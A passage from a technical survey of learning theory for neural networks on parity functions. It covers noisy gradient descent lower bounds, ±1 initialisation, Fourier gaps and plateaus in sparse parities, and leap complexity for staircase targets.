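1. Choose a cutoff ε = exp(−|S|/18). In the altered run, replace every gradient shorter than ε by zero. The noise hides such small changes, so after T steps of size η no event can differ in probability between the two runs by more than εη√T/(2σ).
2. The altered run is a pure random walk until it reaches weights where the gradient is at least ε. A Gaussian random walk that starts from Gaussian weights has a Gaussian distribution at every step, so the coefficient bound applies each time. The probability of reaching such weights within the run is at most (T + 1)·ε.
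3. A network at the end of a random walk has a correlation of less than ε with the parity, except with probability ε.

The probability that the trained network has a correlation of at least ε with the parity is therefore at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·ε. This bound holds for each fixed S that is large enough, including the full set.

### How large the parity has to be

The theorem requires d to be at least 30 and

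|S| ≥ 72 · the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)),

where n is the number of hidden units. For 3,000 units, 3,000 input bits, a million steps and σ = 1, |S| has to be above about 2,260. Experiments fail far earlier. The 2017 network failed on random parities at around 30 bits, and networks with several kinds of starting weights failed on the full parity of 50 bits in later experiments.

Much of this difference arises because the theorem gives a stronger guarantee than anyone needs. At |S| = 2,264, it bounds the correlation below 10^−54, except with probability below 10^−48. Repeating the three steps with a total failure probability of about 2% and a step size of 1 lowers the requirement to roughly 440 bits. The coefficient bound is also loose, as the exact values for small d show.

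The remaining difference matters more for interpretation. With σ = 1, the noise added at each step is as large as the initial weights, and after a million steps the weights have drifted to about a thousand times their initial size. Ordinary training has nothing like this much noise or drift. The theorem therefore establishes that the difficulty grows exponentially with |S| in this setting, but it doesn't explain why a 50-bit run is hard. That difficulty comes from the Fourier coefficients, which are already tiny at 50 bits, together with the sampling noise of small batches.

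### Why weights of +1 and −1 succeed

In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe and colleagues proved that changing only the starting weights can make the full parity easy. Suppose every input weight of a hidden unit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The products w_j·x_j are then also ±1, and w·x equals d minus twice the number of products that are −1. Hence

x₁·x₂·…·x_d = (w₁·w₂·…·w_d) · (−1)^((d − w·x)/2).

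For example, let w = (+1, −1, −1, +1) and x = (−1, −1, +1, +1). Then w·x = 0, so two of the four products wᵢxᵢ are −1. The product of the weights is +1, so the parity of x is (+1)·(−1)² = +1, which matches the product of the entries of x.

So each unit's weighted sum determines the parity, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. The possible sums are two apart, and the parity alternates from one to the next. With Gaussian weights, neighbouring sums come from unrelated inputs, and their parities follow no usable pattern.

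One step of gradient descent can exploit this. Keep the hidden layer fixed, start all output weights at 0 and use the correlation loss. After the step, the output weight of each unit is proportional to its correlation with the parity. If all units have the same bias, that correlation is w₁·w₂·…·w_d times a number Δ that is the same for every unit. For 50 bits and ReLU units without a bias, the size of Δ is about 0.057. For any fixed input x, a unit's contribution to the network's output is then, on average over the random weights,

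(step size) · Δ² · (parity of x).

Individual units are very noisy, but their average points towards the correct label on every input. With enough units, the sum has the right sign on all 2^d inputs at once, except with exponentially small probability. Abbe and colleagues prove that order d⁴ ReLUs are enough, or order d² if the ReLUs are capped at 5. In their experiments, d² capped ReLUs reached perfect accuracy, while ordinary ReLUs needed more, perhaps d³. SGD with any batch size also works, given polynomially many steps. The method extends to parities that leave out a constant number of bits, though the number of units proven to be enough rises to order d⁶ if one or two bits are missing.

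Training both layers with the hinge loss also works. On the full parity, SGD with one example per step makes at most a constant times d³ updates that change the weights, whatever the order of the examples.

### Between ±1 and Gaussian weights

Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to initial weights of ±1 to find where learning begins to fail. They prove that learning with the hinge loss still succeeds if s is at most a small constant divided by d. If s exceeds some fixed constant, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss beats guessing by at most an exponentially small margin. What happens between these two thresholds is an open question.

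A rough heuristic suggests that the change might happen when the noise in each weight has size s around 1/√d. Noise of size s shifts w·x by about s·√d, and sums that differ by 2 have opposite parities, so the pattern should start to blur when the shift is around 1. The experiments are compatible with this estimate. A network with three hidden layers, trained on the hinge loss with batches of 64, learned something at 50 bits with s = 0.1 and s = 0.2, where the shift is about 0.7 and 1.4. In runs with 100 to 200 bits, it did not learn at these noise levels.

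Other simple starting weights failed too. Setting a fifth or more of the ±1 weights to zero prevented learning at 50 bits, as expected, because a first-layer unit with zero weight on even one bit has exactly zero correlation with the full parity. Drawing weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2 also failed. Reversing two bits of weight 1 can change the sum as much as reversing one bit of weight 2, but the parity flips only in the second case. The success of ±1 weights is therefore specific to the full parity and its close relatives, and is not a general method for choosing starting weights.

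### Gradient alignment

For their negative results, Abbe and colleagues define a quantity that applies to any target, network and loss. The gradient alignment of a target is

the average over starting weights of ‖gradient with the target's labels − gradient with coin-flip labels‖²,

where both gradients are averages over all inputs. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues fixed the weights and averaged over many targets. Here the target is fixed and the average runs over starting weights, so the measure works for a single function.

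Suppose the gradient alignment is at most A at the starting weights, and also after adding any amount of Gaussian noise up to what the run itself adds. For the correlation loss, and for networks whose output is a weighted sum of their last hidden units, noisy gradient descent then satisfies

accuracy ≤ ½ + T·√A/(2τ),

where τ is the noise level in the gradient. With A = 10^−20, τ = 0.001 and a million steps, the accuracy is at most 55 percent. The theorem allows any input distribution, not only uniform bits.

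For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and parities on at least half of the bits, Abbe and colleagues prove that A is exponentially small in d. Training then fails if the number of units, the number of steps and the step size all grow more slowly than exponentially. The noise in the gradient can be far smaller than the starting weights, which removes the most artificial feature of Shoshani and Shamir's theorem. Small noise is enough because adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian weights gives larger Gaussian weights, and scaling up all the weights of a ReLU layer only rescales its output. However, Shoshani and Shamir's theorem gives explicit constants and also covers parities on fewer than half of the bits.

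### How much depends on the loss and the number of layers

Both proofs rely heavily on the correlation loss. When the labels are coin flips, the gradient of this loss averages to exactly zero, so only the added noise moves the weights, and they stay Gaussian. The squared and hinge losses produce a gradient even with coin-flip labels, and its effect on the weights is hard to track. In principle, it could move them towards equal sizes, where the parity becomes detectable.

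Shoshani and Shamir's proof for the squared loss covers only a network with a single ReLU. Such a network cannot compute the parity, but when |S| is even and at least 4 it can lower the loss from 1 to 1 − 1/(8|S|²) or less. They prove that under perturbed gradient descent the loss instead stays exponentially close to 1. With one unit, the part of the gradient that does not depend on the labels shrinks the weights towards zero equally in all directions. With several units, the squared loss makes each unit's gradient depend on the others, so the proof no longer works.

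The evidence beyond these cases is experimental. For a single ReLU with the hinge loss, Abbe and colleagues computed the gradient alignment for up to 40 bits. As the number of bits grew, the alignment fell roughly polynomially for ±1 weights and faster than any polynomial for Gaussian ones. A few training steps on random labels did not increase the alignment. They saw the same pattern of success and failure in runs with three hidden layers and the hinge loss, and with one hidden layer and the squared loss.

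The general theorem already applies to deeper fully connected ReLU networks if their gradient alignment is small, but it remains to prove that the alignment is small for parities. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, under both perturbed gradient descent and SGD. SGD is harder to analyse because its noise comes from the examples and depends on the current weights, so it is not equally strong in all directions.

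The choice between ±1 and Gaussian initial weights matters only when the parity involves nearly all the bits. For parities on three or five of 50 bits, Abbe and colleagues found no significant difference between ±1, perturbed and Gaussian initial weights. The main difficulty in learning these parities is identifying the few bits that matter.

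## Sparse parities: a long plateau, then sudden learning

Parities of a few bits lie between the easy functions and the practically impossible ones. On small problems, ordinary networks come fairly close to the statistical query limit of about d^k. Their loss stays flat for most of training, then drops abruptly.

### Fifteen kinds of network

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested how widely this behaviour occurs, using 15 network settings. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or z^k activations. Eight were single neurons with zigzag or wave-shaped activations, which allow one neuron to compute a parity. The last multiplied k weighted sums of the input.

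They trained each network on parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits out of 10, 20 and 30, with eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three distributions of initial weights. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of the four learning rates tried. This criterion is lenient because 20 runs can fail, but with large enough batches nearly all runs succeeded.

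Three other settings were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Two were networks with only k hidden units, barely enough to compute the parity. The third was a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It learned only a few small cases with plain SGD and needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

### Why relevant bits get larger gradients

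If one ReLU unit has input weights that are all 1 and is trained on the correlation loss, the gradient for weight i is, up to a constant factor, a Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off function. The coefficient is the one on the set that differs from the relevant set S only in bit i, as in the proof by Shoshani and Shamir. That set has k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant and k + 1 bits if it is not.

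Coefficients on larger sets are smaller. A majority treats all bits alike, so its coefficient is the same on every set of j bits. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so each coefficient on j bits is at most 1/√C(d, j), which shrinks like d^(−j/2). For even k and odd d, the coefficient on k − 1 bits is exactly (d − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the one on k + 1 bits. With k = 4 and d = 31, a relevant weight therefore gets a gradient nine times as large as an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap.

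For odd k, these coefficients are on sets of even size, and for a majority they are all zero, so the unit needs a bias. With d = 50, k = 3 and a bias of −7, the unit switches on when the 50 bits add up to at least 8. Its coefficient is about 0.0050 on every pair of bits and about −0.0002 on every set of four, so each of the three relevant weights gets a gradient more than 20 times as large as each of the 47 others.

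The gap shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2), and the sampling noise in a gradient averaged over B examples shrinks like 1/√B. The gap therefore becomes detectable when B reaches roughly

1/gap² ≈ d^(k−1).

For d = 50 and k = 3, the estimate is 2,500, compared with 19,600 possible sets of three bits and about 10^15 sets of any size. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, which matter at this scale. For the unit with bias −7, the noise falls to the size of the signal at about 6,500 examples, and reliably ranking the three relevant weights above all the others takes about 25 times as many.

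Exhaustive search over all 19,600 sets would need only a few dozen examples, far fewer than gradient descent uses. The two methods need similar amounts of computation. Gradient descent takes about d operations per unit for each example, so d^(k−1) examples take about d^k operations per unit, which is within a constant factor of the number of sets when k is fixed.

Barak and colleagues turned this argument into a proof for even k, initial weights of ±1 and batches of somewhat more than d^k examples. At that batch size, a single step reveals the relevant bits, and the required number of hidden units depends on k but hardly on d. The proof does not cover their successful runs with small batches or with Gaussian or uniform initial weights. For Gaussian and uniform weights, they computed the gaps exactly at d = 15 and found that a sizable fraction of random units have a gap comparable to that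 of a majority. This suggests that the same mechanism operates there, at least on small problems.

### Progress that the loss does not show

With small batches, the relevant weights grow over many steps. The gradient signal on a relevant weight adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the signal eventually dominates. The loss stays flat until the relevant weights are large enough to outweigh all the irrelevant ones together.

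Barak and colleagues analysed this in a simplified network that can be solved by hand. It divides the input into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. With the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all weights start at 1 and k = 3, the three relevant weights all equal v, which grows at rate v², so v = 1/(1 − t), where t is the training time.

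Now suppose there are 300 bits in three blocks of 100. Each sum equals v times the relevant bit plus the sum of 99 irrelevant bits, which is typically about 10 in size. The sign of the sum is therefore unreliable until v is also around 10. A normal approximation to the sum of the irrelevant bits gives these accuracies:

| Training time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
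| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled but the accuracy has barely changed. Accuracy lags because the weights grow slowly when they are small, and because the product of three unreliable signs is far less reliable than any one of them. The error stays above 49 percent until t is about 0.7, or about 0.97 with blocks of 10,000 bits. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the fraction of training spent on this plateau approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

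In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily during the plateau, and clearly faster than random drift would produce. The Fourier gap also tended to grow during training, which the paper's theory does not explain.

Some networks learn without a plateau. In networks with 1,000 units and the activation z^k, trained with large batches, the error fell steadily from the start. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

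### Is SGD searching at random?

Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that the long plateau followed by sudden success is not just the noise in SGD moving the weights around until they happen to reach a solution.

In a million runs, none succeeded much faster than the median run, though some took far longer. If training amounted to guessing sets of k bits, every guess would have the same chance of being right, so more runs would succeed on the first guess than on any later one.

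The starting weights also largely determined how long a run took. Runs that began with the same weights but saw different random examples finished at similar times. If training were a random search, noise from the examples would have spread out the finishing times.

On parities of three out of 30, 40 and 50 bits, with up to 3 million hidden units, the number of training steps stopped falling once the networks were wide. Width mainly helped by eliminating the slowest runs. By contrast, extra width should speed up a random search, because a thousand times as many units could try a thousand times as many guesses at once.

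The training time grew as a power of d, with an exponent that rose with k, whereas an undirected search over all the weights would take time exponential in d for any k. This scaling alone doesn't rule out guessing among sets of k bits, which also takes about d^k attempts, but the distribution of success times does.

The experiments also make it very unlikely that the networks were doing Gaussian elimination. Networks with 100 hidden units learned a parity on three of 50 bits even when 49 percent of the labels were wrong. Elimination fails at that noise level, but the Fourier gap shrinks only by a factor of 50.

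The power law did not hold for larger d, where the exponent grew, so results at 30 bits do not show how the same training would perform at several hundred. This again differs from guessing among sets of k bits, where the exponent would stay the same. Barak and colleagues suspect that the exponent grows because the weights move during training. The signal is an average over many examples, but SGD changes the weights after every batch, so successive batches measure slightly different gradients. Larger batches would reduce this problem.

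### Reaching d^(k−1) examples

The proof for ordinary ReLU networks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* needs about d^(k+1) examples in total, d² times more than the Fourier gap suggests. Later proofs removed the extra d² factor, first for k = 2.

Glasgow's *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) showed that about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a parity of two of the d input bits. The training is close to normal practice, with ReLU units, small initial weights in random directions, the logistic loss and SGD on both layers at once. Methods that keep the network's features fixed and train only how it combines them need about d² examples.

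Training starts near a saddle point. While the network's output is small, the units hardly affect one another, and in many of them the useful part of the input weights grows exponentially. This part points along x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, depending on the sign of the output weight. After a time of order log d, it dominates the input weights of enough units. The output weights of these units then grow too, which makes their input weights grow faster. A small fraction of useful units can therefore come to determine most of the network's output.

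*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that about d^(k−1) examples are enough for any k up to about √d. Each example provides d gradient entries per unit, so this corresponds to about d^k queries, which matches the statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors when k is fixed. The result also matches a conjectured limit for SGD based on leap complexity, the largest number of new bits that a learner must discover at once.

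The network uses the activation z^k. For k = 2, such units can compute the parity because (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. The gradient involves (w·x)^(k−1), which contains no product of more than k − 1 different bits, so the population gradient is exactly zero for every weight on an irrelevant bit. The method also changes the update rule. All weights start at ±1, and each step multiplies them by 1 − η, then adds +η or −η depending on the gradient's sign, or 0 if the gradient is too small.

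In half of the units, the fixed output weight has the right sign, and the gradient pushes each relevant weight away from zero. A relevant weight of 1 therefore stays at (1 − η) + η = 1. All other weights shrink exponentially, and after about k·log(d)/η steps only these relevant weights are left. The batch size has to be about d^(k−1) so that noise does not flip the signs of the gradient.

| Proof | Values of k | Hidden units | Examples, ignoring logarithms | Steps |
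|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* | even | about k·2^k | d^(k+1) | about d |
| Glasgow | 2 | polylogarithmic in d | d | polylogarithmic in d |
| Kou and colleagues | up to about √d | about 5^k | d^(k−1) | about k·log d |

The method of Kou and colleagues requires knowing k in advance, because k determines the activation function. Treating each weight separately helps only because the relevant directions coincide with individual input bits. No one has yet proved that standard SGD on a ReLU network reaches d^(k−1) for every k.

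### Trading data, width, time and luck

These proofs assume a fresh supply of examples at every step. With a fixed training set, a network can compensate for limited data in other ways. Edelman, Goel and colleagues, in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, express the statistical query bound as a limit on a product. Gradient-based training learns every k-bit parity with probability above δ only if, up to logarithmic factors,

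parameters × steps × examples > δ·C(d, k)/2.

For parities of ten out of 100 bits, C(d, k) is about 17 trillion, so a network with 10,000 parameters that trains for 100,000 steps needs more than about 4,300 examples for an even chance of success. For three out of 100 bits, the same network exceeds the bound within a few steps, so the bound matters only for larger problems. Like other statistical query bounds, it also allows worst-case errors.

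To show that width can replace data, Edelman and colleagues started each hidden unit with s input weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. With probability about (s/d)^k, the s chosen bits include all the relevant ones. Such a unit has a much larger Fourier gap, because it has to distinguish the relevant bits from only s candidates. With about (d/s)^k units, some are likely to start this way, and the number of examples needed is then proportional to s^(k−1)·d². For k = 4, reducing s from 1,000 to 100 lowers the number of examples by a factor of 1,000 but requires 10,000 times as many units.

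They also trained about 200,000 networks with standard methods, many of them on parities of three or four out of 100 bits. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. Starting each unit with only two nonzero weights worked best. When the training set was barely large enough, the networks often fitted the training examples first and learned the parity only much later, a delay known as grokking. In some narrower networks, a larger training set made success less likely, but this effect disappeared at larger widths.

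The benefit of width here is consistent with the earlier finding that very wide networks are not proportionally faster. Fresh examples at every step eventually give even a typical unit enough data, but with a fixed training set, only units with favourable starting weights may be able to detect the signal. A wider network has more of these units.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, argue that the number of units is not the right measure of width, because many units may compute nearly the same function. They use the effective width R, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the units' outputs. If each gradient entry has an error of up to τ, the smallest effective width that reveals a k-bit parity is about

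R ≈ d^(k−1)·τ²,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. The formula counts units that differ only in the signs of their input weights as one unit. Their lower bound for ordinary effective width is weaker by a factor of d.

The matching construction uses units that each read s bits, with enough units that, for any k − 1 relevant bits, some units read all of them. For d = 1,000 and k = 3, units that read 100 bits need about 10,000 examples and a width of about 100. Units that read ten bits need about 100 examples and a width of about 10,000. In both cases, the number of examples times the width is d², or one million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

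Converting precision into a number of examples requires assuming that τ² is about 1/N after N fresh examples. This is accurate while the weights stay fixed, but Singh and colleagues also apply it to training runs in which the weights change. In their experiments with k = 3, the effective width summed over all steps before success grew roughly like d², as predicted. However, they tested only d = 5 to 11, so d² varied by less than a factor of five. Greater effective width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but beyond a certain point the network no longer learned the parity any sooner.

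### Transformers and the cost of more data

More data can also slow training. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with three-layer fully connected networks on parities of half of the d input bits. These parities are not sparse, but d was small enough for learning to be possible.

Each network trained for up to 10,000 steps with batches of 256. The fully connected networks improved with more data. With 8,000 examples they reliably learned parities up to d = 16, and with ten times as many, up to d = 22. The transformers also reached d = 16 with 8,000 examples, but got worse with larger training sets. When every batch was new, they failed at every d above 10. For d = 18, the results were:

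| Training examples | Transformer, training accuracy | Transformer, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% |

With 2,400 examples the transformer memorized the training set. With 80,000 it could not fit the training set in the available time, so the problem was slow optimization, not poor generalization. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the size of the training set, the transformer learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. Part of the slowdown remained at d = 22, where training accuracy was 90 percent with 24,000 examples but only 77 percent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Test accuracy was higher with the larger set, at 70 percent against 60.

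Paren suggests that more varied data may weaken the signal in each gradient relative to the noise, but did not measure this. The Fourier gap does not explain the effect, since it depends on the distribution of inputs, not on how often examples repeat.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and extra regularization (measures that discourage overfitting). They also handled wrong labels better than the fully connected networks, which tended to memorize them.

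## Functions learned in steps: staircases and leap complexity

A parity on k bits causes a long plateau because no smaller group of those bits correlates with the label. Many other functions of k bits have smaller groups that do correlate with it, and a network can learn these functions in steps even if their degree is also k.

### Following the gradient up a staircase

Compare two targets that depend on the same three of the d input bits:

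f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ and g(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both have degree 3. The values of g are ±1 and ±3, so its label is a real number and not a single bit.

Early in training, while the network's output is small, the gradient for the weight on bit i of a hidden unit is, up to a constant factor,

average of (target) · (slope of the unit) · x_i.

If the weights are also small and the activation is smooth, its slope is nearly the same on every input, so this average is close to a constant times the correlation between the target and x_i. For f, that correlation is zero for every bit. For g, it is 1 for x₁ and zero for the other bits, so the weight on x₁ grows.

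Suppose the weight on x₁ has grown so much that a ReLU unit is on exactly when x₁ = +1. Its slope is then ½(1 + x₁), and only inputs with x₁ = +1 contribute to the gradient. On those inputs g equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. Because x₂ is now a term of its own, its gradient signal has risen from 0 to ½. The signal for x₃ is still zero, because x₃ appears only in a product with x₂.

Once the weight on x₂ has also grown, some units can be on only when x₁ = x₂ = +1. On those inputs, g equals 2 + x₃, and the signal for x₃ is ¼. Each term the network learns creates a signal for the next one.

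A missing step interrupts this process. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) analyzes the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. After the network learns x₁, it still has to learn a parity of two bits, because inputs with x₁ = +1 have the label 1 + x₂x₃. Swapping x₂ and x₃ doesn't change the target, so if their weights start out equal, they stay equal. The gradient for both is proportional to their common value v. In the limit of large d, v starts at zero and stays there. For finite d, it starts at around 1/√d in size and grows slowly.

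### Merged staircases and leaps

A function has the merged-staircase property if the sets of bits on which it has nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered S₁, S₂, …, S_m so that each set contains at most one bit that no earlier set contains. The sets need not form a single chain, so x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃ and x₄ appear only together.

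Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalized the property to a number, the leap complexity:

Leap(h) = the minimum, over all orders of the sets, of the largest number of new bits that any set adds.

A function with the merged-staircase property has leap 1. Here is the leap of five functions:

| Function | Degree | New bits at each step, in the best order | Leap |
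|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The order matters because starting the last function with its longest product would add six bits at once. A parity on k bits has only one set, so its leap is k.

The leap determines how many candidates a learner has to test. To learn g on 100 bits, a learner can query the average of y·x_i for each bit to find x₁, then the average of y·x₁·x_i to find x₂, and then the average of y·x₁x₂·x_i to find x₃. This takes about 300 queries, while finding a parity of three bits can take up to 161,700, one for each set of three bits.

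### The conjectured cost and what is proved

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a fully connected network trained on the squared loss, with one fresh example per step, reaches any fixed accuracy after about

d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps,

up to logarithmic factors, and no sooner. The conjecture covers uniform bits and Gaussian inputs. It assumes that the network has polynomial size, that the distribution of its initial weights looks the same in every direction, and that the target depends on a fixed number of bits. For a network of fixed size, the total work is about d times as large, or d^max(leap, 2). For parity on k ≥ 2 bits, this gives d^(k−1) examples and about d^k operations, the same cost as in the previous section.

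The paper's lower bound applies only to methods that use correlational statistical queries (CSQ), which only measure the average of y·φ(x) for some function φ. For Boolean inputs, the complexity of learning with such queries is at least a constant times d^leap. For Gaussian inputs, the proven exponent is only half the leap.

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues mostly settled the case of leap 1 for two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, where the output is an average over many units and SGD closely follows a smooth limiting process. They proved that a function learnable from about d fresh examples must have the merged-staircase property, and that the converse holds for almost all choices of the nonzero Fourier coefficients. In their proof for general merged staircases, the network trains its first layer before its second and uses the activation (1 + z)^L near zero, with L = 2^(8k) for k relevant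 bits. For three bits, L is about 17 million, so the proof does not describe a practical network. For simple chains such as g, much more ordinary smooth activations are enough.

The exceptions have special symmetries. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same if x₁ swaps with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the limiting process, each unit's weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal, so the network's Fourier coefficients on x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are always equal. The target has coefficient 1 on x₁x₃ and 0 on x₂x₃, so the error can't go to zero. Almost any small change to the target's four coefficients removes the problem.

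For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers a narrower case. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a sum of nested products such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, in which each product adds at least two new factors. Abbe and colleagues also had to modify SGD:

- They train the first layer while keeping the output weights fixed and very small, so that the units don't affect one another. They train the output weights afterwards.
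- They project the first-layer weights after each step to keep them bounded. With the output weights frozen the loss does not fall, so the weights on the relevant inputs would otherwise keep growing after the network has found them.

Their experiments train all layers together without projection and still succeed, so the modifications seem to serve the proof and not the learning.

The exponent leap − 1 comes from a race between signal and noise. Suppose D new inputs have to be found at once, with D at least 3. Each relevant weight starts at about 1/√d, and its average gradient is proportional to the (D−1)th power of its current size. With step size s, it reaches a size of order 1 after T steps if

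s·T ≈ d^(D/2 − 1).

The noise from single examples moves each weight by about s·√T, which must stay below the starting size 1/√d. Both conditions hold only if T is at least about d^(D−1).

Leap complexity measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits, not how hard it is to compute the function once they are known. That computation adds only a constant factor when the number of relevant bits is fixed, but it can become the main obstacle when the number grows. Abbe and colleagues give the example x₁ + 2x₂ + … + Px_P plus a parity on some of the same P bits. Its leap is 1 because the network can find all the relevant bits from the single-bit terms, but it must still learn to compute a parity that may involve many of them.

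### From saddle to saddle

When a target has several leaps, the loss stays flat during each leap and drops after it. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on inputs of d = 100 bits. The target had four terms, x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, which add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits in turn. The network learned x₁ in roughly d steps, the second and third terms in roughly d³ steps each, and the last in roughly d⁴.

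Each plateau corresponds to a saddle point of the loss. The network has fitted every term it can reach with the bits found so far, and the gradient for the remaining relevant bits is almost zero. With D new bits to find, the loss falls only as the D-th power of the distance moved along the relevant weights, so the saddle is flatter for larger leaps. Once these weights have grown, the network leaves the saddle, fits the new term and reaches the next saddle. Training therefore fits terms from easy to hard without a designed curriculum.

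In further runs, a five-layer network learned x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ with d = 50, 100, 200 and 400, and the plateaus became more pronounced as d grew. With a constant step size, the theorem gives the right total number of steps but not the shorter times for the smaller leaps. The proof recovers those times only if the step size changes between leaps and the leaps grow in size during training. Real networks appear to achieve them without changing the step size, and the reason is unknown.

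### Linear methods pay for degree

A linear method fixes its features before training and learns only how to weight them. Examples are kernel methods and networks whose first layer stays at its random initial weights. For these methods, the resources needed to learn a target grow with its degree, even when the target has a staircase structure.

A counting argument explains why. With n examples and q features, the learned function is always a combination of at most m = min(n, q) functions, and the labels do not affect which ones. The parities on D of the d bits are uncorrelated, so any m functions can capture, on average, at most a fraction m/C(d, D) of each parity's mean square. With 10,000 examples and 100 bits, a linear method can capture on average at most about 6 percent of the mean square of a parity on three bits. The same limit applies to the product x₁x₂x₃ in the staircase g. Abbe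 and colleagues used this argument to prove a lower bound of order d^D examples for targets of degree D.

The table compares three targets of degree 6, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures for networks follow the conjecture.

| Target | Leap | Examples for a network | Examples for a linear method, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | d⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | d⁶ |
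| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | d⁶ |

For the parity, feature learning saves only a factor of d. For the full staircase it saves a factor of d⁵.

Part of the advantage comes from choosing later queries based on earlier answers. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, considered the four-step staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. A learner that adapts its correlational queries needs about d of them to learn this function, while one that fixes all its queries in advance, which roughly corresponds to training with a single gradient step, needs about d⁴.

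### Using more than the correlation with the label

The main objection to leap complexity is that its lower bound covers only correlational queries. General statistical queries may use any function of the label, such as its square or whether it exceeds 3. Gradients of the squared loss depend on the label only through correlations, but gradients of other losses can depend on it in other ways.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with

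y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄,

which has leap 3. The label is 4 when all four bits are +1, −2 when one of them is −1, 0 when two are, 2 when three are, and −4 when all four are. The average of y·x₁ over the 16 combinations is zero, as the Fourier expansion requires. But the average of y³·x₁ is 6, and the other three bits give the same value. A learner that cubes the labels first can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time, and the cost falls from about d³ queries to about d.

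Changing the loss can have a similar effect. The slope of the absolute loss |N(x) − y| with respect to the output is +1 or −1, depending on whether the output is above or below the label. If the output is still zero, the gradient contains the correlation between x₁ and the sign of y, which is −1/8 in this example. With the squared loss, the corresponding term is zero.

Joshi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For each loss, they define a leap that counts a set of bits as detectable if gradients of that loss can reveal it. With the squared loss, this leap equals the correlational one, and with the absolute loss it always equals the leap for unrestricted statistical queries. When SGD trains a two-layer network in the mean-field regime on uniform bits, it learns from about d examples if the leap for its loss is 1, again apart from degenerate coefficients, and gets stuck otherwise.

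### Reusing a batch

Training can also escape the correlational bound by using the same examples twice, without changing the loss. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studied Gaussian inputs and the squared loss, with batches whose size is a fixed multiple of d.

During the first step, gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input x to a unit's weights, in proportion to its label y. When the same example comes up again, the unit's weighted sum on that example contains a new term. This term is the inner product of x with itself, which is about d, times the label and a factor of order 1/d. The sum therefore changes from h to roughly h + c·y, plus noise from the other examples, where c depends on the step size and on h. The example's contribution to the second gradient is now proportional to

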